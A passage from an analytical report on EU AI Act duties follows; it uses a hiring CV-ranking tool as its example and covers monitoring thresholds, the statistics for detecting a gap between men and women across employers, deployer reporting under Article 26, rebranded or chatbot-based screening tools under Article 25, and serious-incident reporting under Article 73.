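| Suitable people among low-ranked applicants | Employers interview a few at random | Quarterly | More than 1 in 10 suitable | Head of product | Warn employers; revise the scoring rules |
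| Stability of the ranking | The firm re-ranks 3,000 stored test applications | Weekly, and at every model change | More than 2% of the top fifth drop out of it | Lead engineer | Return to the previous model version |
| CVs the tool cannot read | Logs | Daily | More than 1% | Lead engineer | Pass these CVs to the recruiter unranked |
| Whether recruiters look down the list | Logs | Quarterly | Recruiters open fewer than 5% of CVs below twentieth place | Head of product | Change the screen and the instructions for use |
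| Complaints of discrimination | Employers, applicants | On arrival | One credible complaint | Compliance lead | Investigate with the employer; pause ranking for that vacancy |

The table omits accuracy, although Article 15 requires an appropriate level of it. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that the Act relies too heavily on accuracy. A fraud detector that never flags anyone is worthless, yet it is 99% accurate if 1% of transactions are fraudulent. The study proposes replacing "accuracy" in Article 15 with "performance", measured in whatever way suits the use. In hiring, the firm cannot even calculate the tool's accuracy, because it has no results for rejected applicants. The random interviews are a partial substitute. If 50 employers each interview two low-ranked applicants a quarter,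 the firm gets 100 results, enough to tell a tool that misses 5% of suitable people from one that misses 20%, but not from one that misses 8%.

 These percentages are shares of the low-ranked group: 5% means that one low-ranked applicant in twenty turned out to be suitable.

The firm should set its thresholds before it collects the data. Article 9(8) requires providers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, and the same reasoning applies to monitoring, because a manager who sees a four-point gap before setting the limit will be tempted to set it at five. Whoever makes the decision also needs the power to switch the ranking off without asking the sales department. In a firm of ten people, the founder may both make that decision and run sales, so the plan could have the ranking switch off automatically if nobody records a decision within, say, five working days of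 a threshold being crossed.

### One employer and fifty employers

Take the shortlisting gap at a single employer. In one quarter, 200 men and 200 women apply. The recruiter, working from the tool's list, shortlists 40 of the men (20%) and 30 of the women (15%). The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance fluctuations, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.038

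or 3.8 percentage points. The gap of 5 points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from women being 2 points ahead to men being 12 points ahead. An employer who looked at these figures and did nothing would be behaving quite reasonably.

Suppose that 50 such employers use the tool and all see the same rates. Together they have 10,000 applicants of each sex, of whom recruiters shortlist 2,000 men and 1,500 women. With 50 times the data, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √50, or about 7, to 0.54 points. The same 5-point gap is about 9 standard errors, and the confidence interval runs from 4 to 6 points, so chance is no longer a serious explanation. If recruiters had shortlisted women at the men's rate, 500 more women would have reached the next stage.

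None of the 50 employers could have found this gap alone, and the firm needed their data to find it. The firm's logs hold scores and ranks, but not the applicant's sex, which the tool has no reason to process, or the recruiter's final choice, which is usually stored in the employer's own personnel software. Each employer would have to send only four numbers a quarter: how many men and women applied, and how many of each were shortlisted. The firm does not need all 50 to cooperate. With about 1,700 applicants of each sex, or nine employers of this size, it would have an 80% chance of seeing a 5-point gap exceed the threshold of 3 standard errors. In its first year, with two or three customers, it would probably have too few applicants to detect the gap.

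Comparing applicants by ethnicity or disability is legally harder than comparing them by sex, because data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and disability but not to data on sex. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Recital 9 of the Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, because their actions can also cause bias. Employers can therefore now do this counting themselves, where strictly necessary, and send the firm only the totals.

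The calculation treats applications as independent and assumes the true gap is the same at every employer, but in practice employers differ. If the true gap varied between employers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 50 of them would still be between 5 and 6 standard errors from zero, so the conclusion would still hold. Some people also apply to several of the employers, which weakens the evidence a little more because the tool judges the same CV more than once.

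### What pooling can hide

Pooling data from several employers can produce a gap between men and women that exists at none of them. Suppose one employer has 300 male and 100 female applicants and shortlists 30% of each group, while another has 100 male and 300 female applicants and shortlists 10% of each. In the combined data, 25% of men and 15% of women are shortlisted, a gap of more than 3 standard errors. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The firm avoids it by calculating the gap separately at each employer, ideally for each vacancy, and then averaging the results.

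Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. If the tool favours men by 5 points at 25 warehouses and women by 5 points at 25 care homes, the average gap is zero even though the tool is unfair at all 50. The firm can detect this from the spread of the results, by dividing each employer's gap by its standard error and squaring the answer. With no true gaps, these squares would average about 1. Here they would average about 2.7, which over 50 employers is far more than chance can explain.

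Pooling can also hide a gap at a single employer. If an employer shortlists 25% of men and 5% of women, the gap is 20 percentage points, or almost 6 standard errors when that employer is analysed alone. Pooled with 49 employers that have no gap, it moves the average by only 0.4 percentage points, which is less than one standard error. The plan therefore needs to check each employer separately as well as the pool. It should also analyse each version of the tool separately, since a year's average can hide a problem that began with a model update in November.

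More checks mean more false alarms. A firm that compares ten pairs of groups each quarter makes 40 comparisons a year. With a threshold of 2 standard errors, it can expect nearly two false alarms a year, and staff will soon learn to ignore them, as nurses did with the sepsis alerts. With a threshold of 3, it can expect one about every nine years. The minimum gap of 3 percentage points is also needed because, with 500 employers, a gap of half a point would reach 3 standard errors but might not justify disrupting everyone's recruitment.

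### From a crossed threshold to a correction

A gap in shortlisting could come from the tool, but also from differences in applicants' experience or from recruiters favouring men. The compliance lead should first compare the ranking with the shortlist. If women are as well represented as men in the tool's top fifth but recruiters pass over them, the scoring may be fine, and the firm should tell the employers. If women are already missing from the top fifth, engineers can alter one feature of the test CVs at a time and see which changes affect the score. They might find a rule that penalises career breaks, which lowers the scores of women who took parental leave. They would then remove the rule, re-rank the 3,000 stored applications, and check the next quarter's counts.

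The firm may not wait for that investigation to end before it acts. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that considers, or "has reason to consider", that its system does not conform with the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform the deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system back from existing customers or puts it out of service. If the tool runs in the cloud, the firm can disable the ranking for every employer within minutes, leaving them with an unsorted list. The article does not require the firm to tell applicants, so those the tool ranked too low will benefit only if the employer re-ranks a vacancy that is still open.

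If the system presents a risk in the sense of Article 79(1), Article 20(2) also requires the provider to investigate the causes immediately, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and to inform the market surveillance authority. These duties apply even without a serious incident, which has its own reporting deadlines. Hacker and colleagues point out that product law counts a danger as a risk only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose, so not every danger triggers these duties.

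It is not obvious when a gap counts as non-conformity, since none of Articles 8 to 15 prohibits a gap of 5 points. But Article 9 requires the firm to have judged the remaining risk acceptable. If its risk file sets the acceptable gap at under 3 points, a confirmed gap of 5 that stems from the tool shows that this judgement no longer holds. A firm that writes down a stricter limit therefore has to act sooner, which gives firms a reason to write down loose limits or none. An authority should therefore ask why a provider chose its thresholds before asking whether it kept to them.

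Correcting the tool can require a new conformity assessment, because an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a "substantial modification". The firm can avoid much of this reassessment by describing likely corrections in advance, such as reweighting the scoring rules or returning to an older model, along with the tests each one must pass. Otherwise, it has a reason to delay corrections that Article 20 requires it to make immediately.

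### How the binding template became guidance

The original Article 72(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026. This binding set of detailed rules was to contain a template for the plan and a list of elements to include. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the compulsory format and give providers more flexibility. The final law requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states.

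*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the template as voluntary, which is right for the small firm. The position of manufacturers and banks is less clear, because paragraph 4 still lets them integrate the AI elements into their existing systems "using the template". Read literally, this could mean that a company choosing integration must use the template. The Commission could settle this with one sentence in the guidance.

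Hacker and colleagues wrote their study while the binding version was still law. They interviewed 15 organisations in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants, from start-ups and banks to civil society groups. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work. The sample is small and nobody in it had yet run a plan under the Act, so the interviews are better evidence of what companies feared than of what the duty costs. Hacker and Kilian wrote the study's legal part, which contains the comments on Article 72.

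They welcome the template and the list of elements, which make abstract duties usable, particularly for small companies. They want the authorities to consider small companies' limits when judging what is proportionate. They object to the timetable because six months between the template in February 2026 and the start of the duty that August looked too short for many providers.

The Omnibus addresses these points only in part. It postponed the duties, as the study had proposed, but providers of Annex III systems now have three months between the template and the first deadline, half the period that Hacker and Kilian considered insufficient. Makers of Annex I products have eleven months. Because the template no longer binds anyone in the firm's position, the firm can write its plan now without the risk that a compulsory format will make it start again. However, it loses the assurance that filling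 in an official form would have given it. Plans in a common format would also have been easier for the authorities to compare, which matters if *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, by Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), is right that the Act should serve at first as a framework for learning which measures work.

Hacker and Kilian also propose moving all the product sectors in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Article 72 would not bind manufacturers directly. The legislators moved only machinery. The second half of Article 72(4) lets financial institutions integrate AI monitoring into their existing systems. Hacker and Kilian overlook this when they object that the Act lets these institutions integrate only quality management and makes them monitor AI separately. They are more convincing when they question whether a deployer always knows more than the provider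 about how a system behaves, since each side holds half of the data in the hiring example.

### The standards a firm can use meanwhile

One of the three relevant standards is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a quality management standard, the first written for the Act, in July 2026. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the burden then shifts to the authorities to disprove a provider's compliance.

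The standard mainly concerns Article 17, so it helps the firm show that it has a monitoring process, but not that the process measures the right things. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the October 2025 draft, gives post-market monitoring about two pages, alongside clauses on suppliers, changes to systems, serious incidents and nonconformities. It is meant for providers of any size.

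The risk management and logging standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has a chapter on collecting information after sale, reviewing it and acting on it. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on this draft until 11 November. The logging draft, which includes a clause on events to record for post-market monitoring, is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. The quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would have legal effect from about the end of August 2027, just before the Commission's guidance is due.

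To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain delayed drafts could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The organisations call this exceptional and temporary, but it means that a first edition may contain faults that someone has already pointed out.

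Lewis and colleagues have a more basic worry, that large multinationals can afford to send experts to standards committees while small firms and civil society groups struggle to keep up. They add that standards bodies have traditionally confined fundamental rights to non-binding reports. The new drafts partly address the second point by counting interference with fundamental rights as a harm, alongside injury, so an unfair ranking falls within their scope. But the detailed discussion of fundamental rights in the risk management draft is in an annex that is only informative. Price is a smaller obstacle, but it matters to a firm that needs several standards, since DIN sells this draft alone from €173.40.

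The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A firm that follows it fully will still have to decide whether a gap of 3 percentage points between men and women is tolerable, and defend that decision if an authority asks.

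## The deployer's duty to watch and report: an employer using the tool

The firm has to get most of the figures in its monitoring plan from employers, whose duties are in Article 26 and begin on 2 December 2027. One of the 50 employers in the earlier calculation has 200 male and 200 female applicants a quarter.

### Before and during a vacancy

The employer's first duties apply before the tool ranks anyone. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers, including employees who apply for promotion, that it will use a high-risk system at the workplace. Under paragraph 11, it must also tell outside applicants that they are subject to the tool. It does not have to tell them their score or rank, so a line in the job advertisement would probably be enough.

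Paragraph 1 requires the employer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the tool's instructions for use. If the instructions limit the tool to office jobs and to CVs in English or German, an employer that uses it to rank Polish-language CVs for warehouse jobs breaks the law, even if the ranking looks good.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is probably the hardest to secure, because a recruiter whose manager questions every departure from the tool's ranking cannot really overrule it. The requirement that overseers be competent is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy in Article 4, which already applies. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council reduced Article 4 to a duty to take measures that support staff knowledge, with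 no guaranteed level.

The employer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data. It doesn't write the CVs, so this duty mostly covers the job description and the files it uploads. An employer that pastes in a ten-year-old job description that asks for obsolete software will get a bad ranking even if the tool works properly. The firm would see odd scores in its logs but wouldn't know the cause.

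### Whom to tell, and how fast

Paragraph 5 requires the employer to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". It then sets out three reporting duties, which differ in whom the employer must inform, how quickly, and whether it must stop using the tool.

| What the employer has | Example | Whom it must tell | How fast | Must it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance data | Shortlisting counts for the quarter | The provider, "where relevant" | No time set | No |
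| Reason to suspect a risk under Article 79(1) | A recruiter finds that everyone with a career break is in the bottom fifth | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
| A serious incident | The employer establishes that the tool led it to reject women unlawfully | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | The text doesn't say |

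For a suspected risk, the employer needs only "reason to consider", not proof, that the tool may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the risks listed on the European Commission's *Article 79* page. A 5-point gap in one quarter would not normally meet that standard, because chance easily explains it. The pattern with career breaks would, because it suggests a cause in the tool and would recur at every employer.

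The duty to suspend appears only in the sentence about suspected risks. As worded, an employer that has identified a serious incident must inform everyone immediately but may keep ranking applicants. This usually makes no difference, because the incident also gives reason to suspect a risk. But that sentence covers only risks that arise from use in accordance with the instructions. If the employer ran Polish CVs through the tool and wrongly turned away 60 people, it would have broken paragraph 1, but the sentence would not require it to stop or to report. The firm would want to hear about this kind of misuse, since its instructions have to warn of risks from misuse it can reasonably foresee.

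An employer must report a serious incident to the provider first. This order makes sense because the provider can switch off the ranking for all 50 employers while an authority is still reading the report. If the employer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duty under Article 73 passes to the employer. Small software firms sometimes go out of business, so employers should know in advance which authority to contact.

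After a report of a suspected risk, the authority must evaluate the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the risk exists. If it finds a breach, it can order a correction within at most 15 working days, but Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation. Article 26 also doesn't specify when the employer may resume using the tool. Presumably it can once the firm has corrected the fault or shown that there was none. Until then the employer has to sort CVs by hand, so it should keep someone who is able to do this.

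### What "where relevant" might mean

The Act does not define when performance data is relevant enough to send to the provider. The better reading is that the reference to Article 72 makes relevant whatever the provider needs for its monitoring, because an employer cannot judge from its own data alone whether a gap matters. On a narrower reading, the employer reports only what strikes it as unusual. An employer with a gap of 5 points would then send nothing, as would the other 49 employers, and the provider would never see that the combined gap is 9 standard errors.

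The Act also sets no format or frequency for this information and does not settle who can access logs. The employer and the firm must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but Article 26 gives neither the right to see the other's.

Official guidance may help eventually. In May, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines dealt only with classification and that guidance on obligations would follow. The Commission's plans for 2026, reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, include guidelines on deployers' obligations. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26, but the amended provision gives no date for them.

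### Writing the reporting channel into the instructions

The firm can fill most of these gaps itself. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what instructions for use must contain "at least", including contact details, expected accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret logs. The list does not include a reporting channel, but the firm can add one. Because the employer must monitor on the basis of the instructions, a request placed there carries more legal weight than the same request in an email. A clause might read as follows.

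> Within 15 working days of the end of each quarter, enter on the Monitoring page how many men and women applied for each vacancy and how many of each you shortlisted. Combine vacancies that had fewer than ten applicants of either sex. Do not enter names or attach CVs. Tell us within two working days if a ranking looks wrong to the recruiter, if an applicant complains or asks for an explanation, or if you change the way you write job descriptions. If you suspect that the tool treats a group unfairly or could cause other harm, switch off ranking under Settings. Applications will then appear in order of arrival. Call us on the number below and inform your market surveillance authority the same day, even if you are not sure. You can download the scores, ranks and version numbers for your vacancies at any time. Each quarter we will send you your results next to the average for all employers and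 tell you about any fault we have found.

The last paragraph matters as much as the first because it gives the employer information in return for its figures. An employer that learns its gap is twice the average has a reason to keep sending them.

An employer could object that instructions for use are meant to explain a product, not to demand statistics. The objection has some merit for the quarterly counts but very little for the reporting of suspected risks, which Article 26 requires anyway. Because only the authority can enforce Article 26, the firm should put the same clause in its sales contract, which it can enforce itself.

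A provider could also list so many monitoring tasks in its instructions that, whenever something went wrong, the employer would turn out to have neglected one of them. Article 13 requires instructions to be concise and comprehensible, which gives an authority grounds to object, but providers worried about liability will still be tempted to write them this way.

### Whether employers will report

A recruiter who sees only the top of a ranked list can easily notice an unsuitable candidate in third place, but would find it almost impossible to notice a suitable one in 180th. Unless prompted, employers will mostly report crashes, unreadable files and embarrassing recommendations, problems the firm would probably hear about anyway.

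An employer can also test the tool directly. It can take 20 real CVs with the identifying details removed, give each one a man's first name and then a woman's, and run both versions. If the woman's version scores lower in 16 of the 20 pairs, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 85. This test detects bias much more clearly than the quarterly count because only the name changes. It would miss the penalty for career breaks, however, because both versions contain the same break. The instructions could describe this check and a similar one for career breaks, so that a personnel department without a statistician can run them.

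Reporting the four quarterly numbers takes an employer modest effort. The random interviews in the firm's plan take more, since two interviews with low-ranked applicants might take a recruiter half a day. The benefit goes mainly to applicants and the other employers, so each employer would prefer the other 49 to do the work. The firm needs shortlisting counts from only about nine employers to detect a 5-point gap, but the employers that volunteer may well be the ones that take fairness seriously. Suppose 10 employers report and have no gap, while 40 don't report and have a gap of 5 points. The firm would see an average near zero when the true average was 4 points. It should therefore follow up on missing returns and treat a low response rate as a finding in its own right.

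Fear of liability is harder to overcome. An employer that reports a suspected bias creates a dated record of what it knew. If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to inform the bodies that protect those rights, so the report may reach the national equality body. Under EU discrimination law, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, and its own report could supply such facts. Article 26 offers no protection to an employer that reports in good faith. It also requires the employer to suspend the tool, so an employer that reports before others do also loses the use of the tool before them.

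The law discourages silence with fines. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook*, a vendor's guide, puts the maximum for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But fines work only if someone can show that the employer had reason to suspect a risk, which is difficult if the employer never tracked the tool's results. The rules therefore put the most pressure on employers that already monitor carefully. Authorities could partly correct this by requesting monitoring records from employers at random, rather than only after a report.

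Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the EU's new product liability directive, which treats AI software as a product and gives claimants access to evidence, according to agentliability.eu's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*. This adds a worry for hospitals and other users of systems that can injure people, because a message to the manufacturer about a missed alert could become evidence. It matters less in hiring, because the directive compensates injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed job.

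### Sending applicants' data

The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, with narrow exceptions, so the employer needs a legal basis for passing on anything about an identifiable applicant. A legal duty to report can provide that basis. The duty is clear for a serious incident, but for ordinary performance data it depends on the words "where relevant", which makes it a weak basis. Applicants also sent their CVs to get a job, and helping a software firm check its product is a different purpose. The firm's lawyers and the employer's may disagree for months about whether 300 CVs can be shared.

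Counts avoid most of the problem because a figure such as "200 women applied and 30 reached the shortlist" identifies nobody. The clause sets a minimum group size because "one woman applied" would identify her to anyone at the firm who can open the logs for that vacancy.

The employer may check for bias by ethnicity, disability and other specially protected traits under the new Article 4a, but paragraph 1(d) prohibits sending such data to other parties or letting them access it. The employer can send totals for large groups to the firm, but not a spreadsheet with a row for each person. It is less clear whether the employer may store the spreadsheet with a cloud company that works on its instructions. Data protection law does not class such a company as a "third party", but Article 4a uses the broader phrase "other parties".

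Article 4a already applies to deployers of every kind of AI system, so an employer does not have to wait until December 2027 to start collecting figures for ethnic minorities. The article does not require it to collect them, so an employer that would rather not know the figures can choose not to, unless the instructions or the contract require otherwise.

The firm can do more about the effort of reporting than about the other obstacles. If the tool connects to the employer's personnel software and fills in the quarterly counts automatically, the recruiter only has to approve them. The employer will be less willing to share suspicions of bias, because software doesn't remove its reasons to keep quiet.

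### Police forces and banks

Neither Article 26(5) nor Article 72 covers "sensitive operational data" held by law enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data that relates to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime and could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. The exclusion applies only to the data, so a police force that uses a high-risk system to assess the reliability of evidence must still monitor the system, and must suspend its use if it suspects a risk.

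In policing, however, the details of the case often show that the system failed. A provider that learns only that one assessment in May was wrong cannot reproduce the error. The police force initially decides what is sensitive, and the provider cannot check that decision. Disclosure can seldom jeopardise a trial that has ended, so a force could reasonably send fuller reports on closed cases, although Article 26 does not require it to.

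The authorities see somewhat more than the provider. When police use a biometric system to identify people from recorded footage, they must document each use in the case file and show that record to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request. They must also send both authorities annual reports. These disclosures exclude sensitive operational data too, and a report may combine several deployments, which could hide one that performs badly.

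A different exemption lets financial institutions fulfil their duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The parallel rule for providers in Article 72 covers only systems in point 5 of Annex III, such as credit scoring, but the rule for deployers has no such limit. Read literally, it lets a bank that uses the CV-ranking tool meet its monitoring duty through rules written for its financial business, which are unlikely to require it to check how many women it shortlisted. The bank would therefore be less likely to find a risk or an incident, though it would still have to report one.

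### Applicants who complain or ask why

Affected people can supply information that the employer does not have or would prefer not to send. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person may ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with some exceptions. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

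This right exists only where no other EU law provides it. Data protection law already provides a similar right for decisions that a computer makes alone, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect. In hiring, Article 86 applies if a recruiter read the CV and rejected the applicant, but if the tool ranked the applicant 180th and nobody opened the CV, the tool arguably decided alone and data protection law applies. Applicants cannot know which happened, so the employer might as well answer every request in the same way.

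Requests for explanation would also be useful for monitoring. To answer one, someone has to retrieve the score, read the CV and work out why it scored as it did, a review that low-ranked applications otherwise never get. The employer in the example rejects about 1,320 people a year before the interview stage. If one in a hundred asks for an explanation, the employer will review about 13 cases a year, and the 50 employers together will review about 660. People who ask are not a random sample, so these cases can reveal a fault but not how common it is. The Act requires the employer to pass this information to the firm only if it is "relevant", which is why the example clause mentions requests for explanation.

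*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that without an explanation, people cannot challenge an unfair decision and deployers escape scrutiny. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A cautious employer who notices this will be tempted to give explanations that are correct but uninformative.

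Complaints under Article 85 do not go through the employer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page explains that anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* stresses that organisations can complain too, and that complainants need no specific interest in the matter. This helps in hiring because a trade union that hears from 40 rejected members can see a pattern that no single applicant could.

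The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not require it to investigate each one or to tell the provider. A complaint could therefore sit in a file in one country while the provider, monitoring its tool in good faith in another, does not hear of it. The complaint route is also confusing for applicants. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office has its own complaint form for the systems it supervises, and national authorities handle complaints about the others. The right form can depend on whether the same company developed the tool and the model, which an applicant has no way to find out. The AI Office may, however, refer a complaint to the national authority.

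The simplest remedy would be for the employer to provide an address for complaints and send the firm a copy of each one. Article 27 of the amended Act, reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies and private companies providing public services to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe their arrangements for complaints. This rule applies to a town hall that buys the CV-ranking tool, but not to an ordinary private employer.

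### When the employer sets up a chatbot instead

Now suppose that instead of the employer buying the tool, someone in its personnel department writes a prompt that tells the employer's general-purpose chatbot to score CVs from 0 to 100 against a job description. The department saves the prompt as a shared assistant, and ten recruiters start using it. The chatbot's maker sells it for general office work.

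Under Article 25(1)(c), the employer becomes the provider if it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. A shared assistant with a fixed scoring prompt should meet that test. The employer could argue that it merely misused the chatbot, because the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions and sales material, which a customer cannot change. But the article lists deployers among those who can become providers and expressly includes general-purpose systems, and it would have almost no application if a customer's use could never change the intended purpose. A recruiter who once pastes in four CVs and asks which looks best is a harder case, which the Commission's planned guidelines on the value chain ought to address.

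If the maker advertises the chatbot on its website by showing it shortlisting candidates, hiring is part of the intended purpose. The maker would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the employer would only be a deployer.

As a provider, the employer takes on the duties in Article 16, even if its system is essentially a paragraph of instructions to a chatbot. It must have a quality management system and technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, register the system and apply a CE marking. Article 16 does not mention monitoring or incident reports, but Articles 72 and 73 also apply because Article 25(1) makes the employer a provider for the purposes of the whole Act.

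This arrangement is poor for monitoring. The employer is now both provider and deployer, so its duty to inform the provider means informing itself. It has data on its own applicants but none from other employers. If 50 employers set up the same chatbot in the same way, they would count under the Act as 50 providers of 50 systems, and nobody would have a duty to combine their results. The one company that serves all 50 has no duty under Article 72, because it is not the provider of a high-risk system. Meyers and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models have comparable duties after release only if their models pose systemic risk.

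The employer also cannot follow much of the firm's monitoring plan. It can re-rank a set of stored CVs every week and notice if the order changes, but it may not be able to find out which model version ranked them or return to the previous one.

A similar problem can arise if an employer puts its logo on the firm's own tool, because Article 25(1)(a) then makes the employer the provider of that copy in place of the firm. If all 50 employers did so, the monitoring duty would move from the only company that can see the whole pattern to 50 personnel departments. The provision allows contracts to divide the obligations differently, so a firm that lets customers rebrand its tool should agree in writing to keep the monitoring duty.

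### What the chatbot's maker owes the employer

Article 25(2) is meant to help a new provider that did not build its system. The amended version on the European Commission's page requires the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one and to give three kinds of help, each where relevant.

The first is technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the new provider meets its duties. Without it, the employer could hardly describe how the system works, let alone assess it. The second is known limitations and failure modes. For example, if the maker tells the employer that the chatbot tends to favour the first CV in a batch, the employer could shuffle the order and average the scores. The employer might take months to discover this tendency alone. The maker must also provide targeted technical access, including for testing and validation, which might mean letting the employer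 run 3,000 test CVs without hitting a usage limit.

The text does not specify whether this help continues. It mentions the conformity assessment in particular, which suggests a single delivery before use. But it also covers whatever the new provider needs to fulfil its obligations under the Act, and monitoring lasts as long as the system does. The maker should therefore also tell the employer about a failure mode it discovers in the second year. In practice, the maker may not know that the employer has become a provider, since nothing in Article 25 requires the employer to tell it. Trade secrets also remain protected, which gives the maker a reason to send less detailed documentation.

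The employer gets none of this help if the maker has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception cancels all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that ends the maker's responsibility for the changed system. The legislators can't have meant that, because the rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documentation. The intended result is that the maker owes the employer nothing under paragraph 2, while the employer remains the provider, with every duty in Article 16.

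The Omnibus made the exclusion more attractive. It spelled out the three kinds of help and added breaches of Article 25(2) to the offences that carry the higher fines. A maker can avoid both the work and the risk of a fine by adding one sentence to its terms of use, and most makers of general-purpose chatbots will probably do so.

There is a decent case for allowing the exclusion. A company that has never tested its chatbot for hiring should be free to say so, and it would be unfair to make it support every risky use that a customer invents. The exclusion can also improve monitoring by giving a careful employer a clear warning. Without documentation, the employer has little hope of completing a conformity assessment, so it will instead buy a dedicated tool from a firm that monitors 50 customers.

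The problem arises with a careless employer, whose recruiters have not read the terms of use and do not know that the company has become a provider. It has no monitoring plan or registration, and it will not report to any authority. The maker might be able to see from its own systems that customers are uploading CVs by the hundred, but it has no duty under Article 25(2) to warn anyone. The maker's exclusion of high-risk use therefore removes the only other company that Article 25(2) would have involved, while the use itself can continue and applicants bear the consequences.

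The Commission could reduce the damage by interpreting the word "clearly" strictly in its guidelines. A sentence on page 30 of the terms should not count as clear if the maker also offers a template for screening candidates. A warning that appears when a user uploads a batch of CVs would be much better evidence that the maker meant what it wrote, and the recruiter would see it while it could still make a difference.

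## Reporting a serious incident to the authorities

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of each member state where it occurred, whether the provider learns of it from an employer or from its own monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 73* page shows that the Omnibus did not change the article, so the text still requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025.

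The Commission missed that date. It published draft guidance and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). A final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). But Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026 (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*), and no final version seems to have appeared since.

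The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is unfinished, with several lists ending in dots and one sentence stopping at a colon. The draft is not binding, but it is the best evidence of how the Commission interprets Article 73.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm.

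| Harm | How the Commission's draft reads it | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, even temporary impairment of a body function, and serious psychological illness | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, damage that requires rebuilding, or loss of records that nobody can reconstruct | 2 days |
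| Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is "widespread" |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property no longer usable for its purpose, with a loss above 5% of the purchase price; for the environment, depends on extent, duration and reversibility | 15 days |

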